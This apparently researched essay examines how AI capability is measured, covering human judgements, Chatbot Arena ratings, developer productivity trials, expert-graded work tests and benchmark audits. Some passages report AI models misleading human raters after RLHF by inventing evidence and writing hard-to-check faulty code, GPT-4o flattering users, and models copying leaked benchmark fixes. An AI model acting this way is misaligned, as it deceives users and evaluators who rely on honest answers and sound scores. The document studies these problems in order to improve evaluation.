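People may fail to tell human and machine text apart because the texts don't differ or because they overlook the differences. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities. They asked people and GPT models to explain short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding, then showed pairs of answers to more than 3,800 other people. Some had to pick the machine's answer and others the human's.

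They measured performance with d′, which is zero for guessing and rises as people get better at telling the machine's answers from the human's. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, d′ fell from 1.36 to 0.77 for people picking the machine's answer and from 1.10 to 0.27 for people picking the human's. The newer model was therefore harder to spot, but the text still contained plenty of clues. A simple statistical classifier using features such as length, punctuation and typing errors was right 98% of the time with GPT-4's answers and 92.5% with GPT-5's.

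Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, found the same gap in a more natural setting. They put 786 people into small online groups to work on tasks such as creative writing, without telling them that some teammates were AI agents. Afterwards, people labelled 32% of the AI teammates and 28% of the human ones as AI. Software could identify the agents very accurately from the conversations, but people relied on impressions, such as how fast or how scripted a teammate seemed, that had little to do with who was human.

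These results support one assumption of the Direct Approach, that human judges use only a small part of the evidence in a text. They also show that this evidence may have little to do with ability. The people in Zhao and colleagues' study made more typing errors than GPT-5, and a classifier can use that difference to identify the machine without assessing which answer showed a better understanding of the story.

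### Votes on which answer is better

Asking people which answer is better comes closer to measuring ability than asking which one a human wrote. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Chatbot Arena, a website based on this idea. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better answer. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

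Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a single number R. The probability that voters prefer model A to model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The software computes the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Only the differences between ratings matter. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the votes, and one with a 200-point lead should win 76%. A model with a 10-point lead should win just 51.4%, and it would take about 4,800 direct comparisons to distinguish that from an even contest with reasonable confidence.

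Giving each model a single rating is a strong simplification. If voters prefer A to B and B to C, the ratings imply that they prefer A to C, though a model might beat one rival on code and lose to another on poetry. The ratings also only compare models with each other, so one model can lead another by 100 points whether both usually answer correctly or neither does.

There is evidence that the votes track quality to some degree. In *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), experts judged samples of the same comparisons and agreed with the site's users between 72% and 83% of the time. Users also ask their own questions, which makes it harder to prepare a model for the test than with a fixed public list.

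But voters also reward presentation. If two models were equally accurate and voters chose the one with neater formatting 60% of the time, that model would lead by 400 × log₁₀(0.6/0.4), or about 70 points.

In 2024 Arena's researchers introduced a correction called style control, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe in *Does Style Matter?*. They added differences in style to the formula, which one can write as

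P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A − s)/400))

Here s is the advantage, in points, that A's style gives it over B. The researchers estimated s from the votes, using the length of the answers and the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. Length mattered most. If a model leads by 20 points but its longer answers account for 50, it trails by 30 after the adjustment for style.

Style control raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B in the rankings and moved two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, below most of the leading systems. On difficult requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place. These changes suggest that presentation had helped some models and hurt others, but style control cannot fully separate style from substance. An answer may be longer because it contains a necessary explanation, and the regression may then remove credit that the model deserved.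 The regression also cannot correct for charm, flattery or confident mistakes unless someone finds a way to measure them.

### Llama 4 and the leaderboard dispute

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced that an experimental chat version had scored 1417 on Arena, which put it in second place. Meta had tuned that version for conversation, and it was not the model people could download. Its answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and said Meta should have made it clearer that the version was customised for human preference. The released model came 32nd when Arena tested it.

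The fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference in scores, because many models score similarly. The episode still shows that a company could gain a large advantage by tuning a model's manner. Anyone who took second place as a sign of Meta's progress would have been judging a model that the public couldn't use.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went beyond one model. They found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could choose which results to publish. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with openly available weights together received less than a third. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, but this doesn't make their figures wrong.

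Arena replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since 2024 and that any developer could use it. It also objected to the paper's figure of a relative gain of up to 112% from training on Arena data, because Singh and colleagues had measured that gain on a fixed set of questions with a language model as the judge, not with live votes. The objection is fair, but the experiment still suggests that the data help developers tune a model to the kinds of requests Arena's visitors make.

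How much private testing inflates a score depends on why the variants' scores differ. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants and each score has a random error of about 10 points. The highest scorer will look about 20 points better than it is by luck, and this advantage will disappear as new votes come in. But if one variant is more appealing to voters, new votes will confirm its lead. Arena can therefore correct for luck by collecting more votes, but this won't establish whether the winning variant is more capable or just more likeable.

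Arena, called LMArena until January 2026, still ranks models by votes on anonymous pairs. It has separate leaderboards for text, coding, images and other uses, and it applies style control by default.

### Training for approval

Developers can also train a model directly on people's approval, or on the output of another model that people already like. The second method is cheap, and in 2023 it seemed to let small teams nearly match ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers and asked crowd workers to compare these models' answers with ChatGPT's. The workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

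Tests with checkable answers, however, showed that the imitation models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that their training examples did not cover well. Training them on more of ChatGPT's answers made them no better at factual questions, and sometimes worse. They had learned to sound as confident and well organised as ChatGPT, and the crowd workers, who often didn't check the facts, rated them as if they also had its knowledge. Starting from a stronger base model helped much more. These models are now old, but the experiment shows that raters can judge two models nearly equal when their abilities still differ greatly.

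In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model is trained on human approval. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers to programming problems and questions about long passages were correct. After training, people approved of the answers more often, but the answers were no more likely to be right. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems.

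The model's errors had become harder for people to catch. On the reading questions, the model selected or invented supporting evidence and argued consistently for false answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the simple tests people wrote to check them.

Suppose raters accept 90% of correct answers both before and after training, but the share of wrong answers they accept rises from 40% to 64%. The likelihood ratio of an approval then falls from 2.25 to about 1.4. Raters would be happier with the model, but their approval would be weaker evidence that an answer was right. People with more time or better tools would accept fewer wrong answers, so the exact figures apply only to hurried evaluators.

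Measurements are not always more reliable than impressions. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively agreeable. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main reward that had limited flattery.

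OpenAI's routine evaluations looked good before the release, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery, so the testers' unease was its only evidence against the favourable results, and it released the update.

The testers were right, although they had only impressions to go on. The users' ratings were also impressions, but they recorded whether people liked an answer, and people can consistently like flattering answers that give bad advice. The testers were looking for changes in the model's behaviour, and their experience with earlier versions probably helped them notice one that nobody had thought to measure. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and later said it would block future releases over concerns of this kind, even when trials with users looked good.

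## What users and experts report about AI at work

OpenAI's expert testers noticed a fault in GPT-4o that its evaluations had missed. People who work with a system may judge it better than those who have read only a few samples of its output. A programmer who uses an AI tool every day, for example, sees its dull and wrong answers as well as its best ones, and has to repair whatever it breaks. But when she says it makes her twice as fast, she is guessing how long the same work would have taken without it.

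### Developers who thought they were faster

Between February and June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared how long programming tasks took with and without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. After the forecasts, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI on each task.

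When AI was allowed, most of the programmers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. They were also free to leave the AI alone if they thought it wouldn't help. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Becker and colleagues estimated

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

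The times included making any changes a reviewer asked for, so nobody could look fast by submitting code that ran but that the project would not accept.

Using AI increased the developers' task completion time by an estimated 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had forecast a 24% reduction, and after the trial they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

When the developers said AI had made them faster, they had already recorded the working times from which the slowdown was calculated. The slowdown would have been hard for them to notice, because each did about 15 tasks, roughly half of them with AI, and the tasks ranged from minutes to hours. Nobody did the same task twice. Becker and colleagues could find the effect only by pooling everyone's tasks and adjusting for difficulty. The raw averages showed a slowdown of 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly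 harder by the developers' own forecasts.

The developers judged other aspects of their work well. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer. But they misjudged how AI would affect those times, and after using it they moved their estimate only 4 percentage points in the right direction, when it should have moved 43. They were still more accurate than the 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts whom Becker and colleagues offered money for accurate predictions. On average, these groups predicted that AI would cut the time by 39% and 38%, respectively.

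Nate Rush, who helped run the trial, says in Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that it doesn't fully explain why the developers felt faster. Screen recordings show that with AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort. That may well have made the time seem shorter, but nobody tested this.

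The trial was not blinded, as Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* notes, because there is no placebo for a coding assistant. Its participants were also unusually hard to help. They knew their code extremely well, their projects averaged over a million lines, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues thought AI might well speed up people working on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The models are now old, so the 19% figure is out of date. The developers' mistaken beliefs are harder to dismiss, because even with better models, users can't see how their day would have gone without AI.

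### The optimists leave the sample

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February.

| Trial | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
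| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates now pointed towards a speed-up, though both new intervals include zero. METR considers them unreliable because, by late 2025, many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20, because he would "feel so painful" if he were randomly assigned to do them without AI.

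Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI (the figures are invented). AI halves the time for four of them and doesn't affect the other six, so it saves four of the 20 hours, or 20%. If the developer keeps three of the four tasks AI helps with out of the experiment, the remaining tasks would take 14 hours without AI, and AI saves one of those hours, or 7%. The experiment therefore underestimates the saving, even if a fair coin flip decides which of the remaining tasks are done with AI.

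The lower pay probably contributed, since METR had paid $150 an hour in the first trial. Some developers also did other things while an AI agent worked, which made it unclear how much time to count for each task. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and found an overall speed-up of 6%. The speed-up was 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This suggests that they had some idea of where AI would help, although TFD tried different cut-offs and chose one that brought out the difference. TFD also made a rough, deliberately high estimate of about 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped them more.

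Based largely on conversations with developers, METR thinks they were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026 than a year before. Its first trial was a sound measurement and showed that developers' impression of AI's effect was mistaken. Their impression in the second trial was probably right about the direction of the effect, but it also made the measurement unreliable, because people who believed that AI saved them hours would not work without it for an experiment.

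Their refusal is also evidence, since it cost them money, but it doesn't show that they were faster with AI. People may also refuse to give up a tool because it makes work more pleasant. In the first trial, many developers kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down.

### Speed and value

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question.

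Speed here means how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI. Value means how much more a worker produces that she, her team or her managers care about. The two come apart when AI changes what people choose to do. Imagine an academic who spends a tenth of her week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and the rest on work that AI doesn't affect. Without AI, the same week's output would take

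0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks

so she can truthfully say that she works 3.9 times as fast. But without AI she would never have built the website. If it is worth no more than whatever she would otherwise have done in those hours, the value of her work hasn't changed at all.

Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group in the survey. METR's best guess is that they knew about the first trial and corrected for it, though they may have overcorrected, or AI may be less useful for their work. METR also examined the seven people who had put their gain in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted two more because their descriptions of what AI agents could do seemed implausible. Another seemed to have agents doing an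 impressive amount of useful work, but METR thought this was better described as an increase in output than in value. It had too little information to judge the other two.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may also have had unusual views about AI. Looking back, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. That was during the first trial, in which developers held a similar belief but were slower with AI. The survey respondents were different people in different jobs, so their estimates may have been right, but they had no better way of checking them than the developers did.

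Researchers can rely less on memory by looking at records of the work. METR analyzed 5,305 transcripts from January 2026 of seven of its staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared these estimates with the time people actually spent. The calculated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. Several of the staff also estimated their own savings, and all of their estimates were lower than the calculated figures.

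METR treats the calculated figures as a soft upper limit on how much AI helped. The figures leave out work people did without Claude Code. For example, someone who is four times as fast for half the day and no faster in meetings for the other half is only 2.5 times as fast overall. The figures also include work that people did only because it took little effort with AI. In one person's sample of eight pieces of work, this extra work made up about 47% of the estimated time.

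IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports that researchers from MIT and Wharton analysed data on over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Agents that write code alongside the developer increased the number of lines by 741% and proposed changes by 65%, but software releases by only 20%. Programmers who judge by the amount of code therefore have reason to feel several times as productive, even though their customers would see a much smaller increase in releases.

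The largest reported gains come from inside an AI company. In November 2026, METR published an 11-week investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the company's most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR called these answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff had answered informal Slack polls with little thought, and one person's gain doesn't carry over to a whole company.

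METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, as measured by an index of benchmark scores, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. This does not refute the figure of 12, which measures something different. An engineer could write code 12 times as fast and still have to wait for a training run. Outsiders cannot properly check METR's estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

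Insiders can be right about AI's effects when careful outsiders underestimate them. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. If the estimate is right, the staff may still have exaggerated their own gains, but they were right that a large change was under way, and the sceptical experts had expected too little.

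### Would a client accept the work?

In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI asked experts to judge what AI produces, rather than asking workers how much it helps them. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, in 44 occupations from nursing to real estate. A typical task includes files and requires a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation ranked unlabeled work by a model and a professional. A comparison took more than an hour on average, far longer than a visitor to Chatbot Arena spends on an answer.

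The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, produced work that experts rated as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), published within the same month by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, seemed to contradict this. The researchers gave AI agents 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for paying clients. Three evaluators compared each result with the freelancer's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

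| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, design |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What the experts decide | Which of two unlabelled pieces of work is better | Whether a client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's |
| Best score at launch, 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best human-judged score since launch | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, as of February 2026) | 15.8% (Fable 5, July 2026) |

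The tests' standards don't differ enough to explain such a gap, since both count a tie with the professional as a success. The judges on the Remote Labor Index knew which work was the human's, which could have biased them against the AI. But much of the work they rejected would have failed by any standard. Nearly 18% of the agents' submissions had corrupted files, and 36% were incomplete. One video ran for 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes.

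Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, suggest that models score poorly on the index because the projects are long and the models are weak with anything other than text. Length now looks doubtful as an explanation, since the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows that agents do no worse on the index's projects that took people longer. Brand and Burnham also think the first tests understated the models' abilities, because the models had only an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. Yet Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the researchers had improved the set-up. The most likely main cause is therefore the kind of work. Even in 2025, the few successes included written reports and code for interactive charts, which are similar to GDPval tasks.

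The experts in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both judged carefully, but they judged different kinds of work, and neither result is much evidence about the other kind. A reader could have concluded that AI was close to matching professionals from the GDPval result alone, or that it was almost useless from the Remote Labor Index alone.

Scores on both tests have risen since then. As of February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top GDPval score at 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties. The company Artificial Analysis runs its own version for newer models, and its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with a rating of 1866. Like a Chatbot Arena rating, that number doesn't measure how often the model's work matches a professional's.

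On the Remote Labor Index, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 15.8%, nearly double the 8.3% of Opus 4.8. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the result to July and gives it as 16.1%. Some of the rise from 2.5% in 2025 is due to better conditions. Agents now get up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticises each draft. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others. A client could pay for the same conditions, so they count toward what AI can do for a client today, but they mean that the rise overstates how much the models themselves improved.

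Neither test covers a whole job. The instructions contain everything the AI needs to know, and it submits its work once, without asking the client questions or getting feedback. Models performed worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to mean that people will delegate more and spend more of their time checking the AI's work, not that AI will replace them.

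Checking AI work takes skill. In GDPval, human experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues report 94% agreement, but agreement that high is easy to reach when almost every project fails, because two judges who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree about as often. The researchers expect agreement to fall as the work improves. Their evaluators spent only about 11 minutes on each project, which is enough to spot a corrupted file but perhaps not a subtle mistake in a building plan.

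The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human judges with an AI agent. It adjusted the agent until its acceptance rate on older models matched the human rate of about 3%. On two newer models, the agent accepted far too many projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for the human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. The agent still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

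One of those projects asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture it had made with an image generator, along with a crude, misshapen 3D model. To catch this, a judge had to open the 3D file and see that it did not contain the bathroom in the picture.

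## What benchmark scores measure and miss

A judge with eleven minutes to assess a bathroom design may never open the 3D file, but a benchmark's designers can decide in advance what everyone has to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* sets such rules for a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Every model gets the same prompt, may run Python code, and must submit its answer as a Python function before using up a million tokens. A model gets one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, however well it explains itself.

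A benchmark score doesn't depend on the reader's taste. Another team can repeat the test, and researchers can give the same problems to next year's model, so they have two measurements on the same scale from which to estimate progress. But a score can mislead if the problems, scoring rule or test conditions are flawed. In 2026, auditors found serious faults in several of the tests that AI developers relied on most.

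### Faulty questions and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each based on a real bug report from an open-source project. The model receives the report and the code from before the bug was fixed, then writes its own fix. Software checks that fix with tests hidden from the model. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each problem. By early 2026, the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems explained the slow progress.

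OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit, in which at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In one, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Another problem describes one bug, but its tests also check the fixes for two others.

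About 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, are faulty. A model that solved all the sound problems and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The apparent slowdown therefore happened just below the highest score a model could be expected to reach honestly. Anyone who took it for a slowdown in AI's programming ability was probably too pessimistic.

Other evidence suggested that the scores were too high. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter that the description doesn't explicitly specify, and the model's reasoning text shows that it recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies, and all three reproduced details of some problems or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix, including the line numbers,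 from only the problem's ID. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems were broken. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on these problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review, with a researcher making the final decisions, found 200 broken problems, and a separate group of engineers found 249.

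A top score of 80% is suspicious if 30% of the problems are broken. Some of the broken problems have tests so lax that an incomplete fix can pass. About a quarter of all the problems are broken in other ways, so a model that solved all the rest would score about 75%. Some of that quarter may still be solvable, but some models also copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test for that reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

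Researchers at Cursor measured how much this mattered, according to a second-hand account by the company Hyrax (2026). They found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% but had looked up the fix in 63% of its successful solutions, which made up about 55 percentage points of its score. When they sealed the records and restricted its internet access, its score fell by only about 14 points, to 73.0%, so it could apparently have solved most of those problems without looking up the fix.

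Errors in FrontierMath lowered models' scores. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 of its 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42% of the set. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's announcement, the corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar. The old version was therefore a reasonable guide to which model was better at mathematics, but it understated how many problems the best models could solve. FrontierMath also has a conflict of interest, since OpenAI paid for its development and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

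### Code that passes the tests

A sound set of tests can still miss requirements that nobody thought to test. For 9.4% of all problems in the SWE-bench Pro audit, the fault engineers chose most often was lax tests. The corresponding figure in the automated review was 4.1%. A model can get full credit on these problems without doing everything the user asked for.

OpenAI points out that people wrote the original bug reports and fixes for other people, often during long exchanges between a project's maintainers and its contributors. The benchmark leaves out these exchanges. A maintainer deciding whether to accept a change may also care whether it is readable, fits the rest of the project, and can be maintained, none of which affects a pass rate. METR's first trial counted the time developers spent satisfying reviewers, which may help explain why models with good scores on coding tests still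 slowed them down.

### How long a test stays useful

According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Its data show that in March 2023, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but only 1% on a mock version of the AIME, a mathematics competition. By August 2025, GPT-5 scored 91% on the mock AIME and 27% on the easier tiers of FrontierMath. GSM8K scores alone would have shown hardly any of this progress, because GPT-4's score was already close to the maximum.

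FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest set, went from mostly unsolved to almost completely solved in about a year. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% in 2025, one problem ahead of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 98%. Between the two scores, Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the original 50 problems. If the old answer key was wrong for all 19, a perfect mathematician could have scored only about 62% on the old version, so the changes account for some of the rise but far from all of it.

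Saturation shows only that a particular test can no longer separate the best systems. Epoch AI has since helped create a much harder one, described in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*. A system has to prove or disprove conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026, and write the proof in a language that software can check. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. This doesn't contradict its 98% on Tier 4, because the people who wrote those problems already knew the answers. Solving two open problems is also more impressive than a score of 3% suggests.

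### One model, two scores on the same day

Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games released in March 2026, but this was only one of its results. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports two sets of results, each from a different harness (the software around the model during the test).

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
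|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. Astra scored far higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The best run in the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 in the Standard harness.

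OpenAI had noticed a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. The company had an interest in finding fault with the harness, but people who use its products get the same two settings that raised Sol's score.

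ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses. It uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter shows what a customer could achieve with the developer's own software. Both are reasonable to measure, but it is not reasonable to compare a score from one with a score from the other. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% from the adapter with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement, at about eight times Sol's score. The programmer Simon Willison gave both of Astra's scores and explained the difference when he wrote about the launch.

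Good software may raise other models' scores even more. Strands Agents says that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if it is right, Astra's 99.9% is weaker evidence of a difference between the models than most readers assumed.

A company can also report the score from its best setting. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6%, before 99.9% appeared on the live site. Two Stanford researchers blamed OpenAI's shifting figures on "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning a test with small changes to find the highest score. In this case, both numbers appear in ARC Prize's results, one for maximum effort and the other for high, so OpenAI seems to have switched to the best of six settings, which added 1.3 points. As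 with the best of ten GPT-2 samples, readers learn less from such a score if they don't know how many others there were, though here the others were nearly as good.

ARC Prize doesn't treat even a perfect score as proof of AGI because the games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, unlike most problems outside a test. But the result refuted its expectation that people would continue to need fewer moves than AI to learn a new game. In the adapter, on 96% of the levels, Astra used fewer moves than the median person who finished the level. This is direct evidence, of a kind no essay could provide, that Astra can learn unfamiliar rules quickly.

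### What the name of a test promises

A test can have correct answers, no leaks and a fair harness and still not measure what its name suggests. Researchers use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. GSM8K, for example, scores short answers to school word problems, but people use the results to support a broader claim about multi-step mathematical reasoning.

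In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a team of 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of these definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that their test measured what it was meant to measure, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. The percentages are approximate because reviewers who assessed the same paper agreed only moderately.

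Bean and colleagues use the AIME as an example of how a test can mislead. Pupils take it without calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A good score doesn't show that a model can handle large numbers, even though both tasks are "mathematics".

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. If tests of reasoning and tests of knowledge measure different abilities, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they didn't. The accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like other tests of bias. A company that reports only this score, as many do, may therefore be telling its customers more about its model's reasoning than about its bias.

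Scores on all these tests can rise together even if no single general ability explains them. Among schoolchildren aged 6 to 16, better readers also run faster, because they are older. Developers likewise improve many of a model's abilities at once by making it larger and training it on more data. Desai and colleagues also left out tasks that take more than one exchange, so their data cannot show whether a model that reasons well can also remember what a user said last week.

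### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If many tests rank models similarly, it makes sense to combine them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, does this with scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

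Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. Their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty, so it should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. To estimate a model's capability from its score, one can turn the formula round:

C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

A score of 72% on ARC-AGI implies a capability of about 149.9, and 74% implies about 150.4. The same difference of two percentage points matters much more near the top, where 97% implies about 162.0 and 99% implies about 167.3. A lucky guess or a faulty question there could move the capability estimate by several points. Because of this saturation, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

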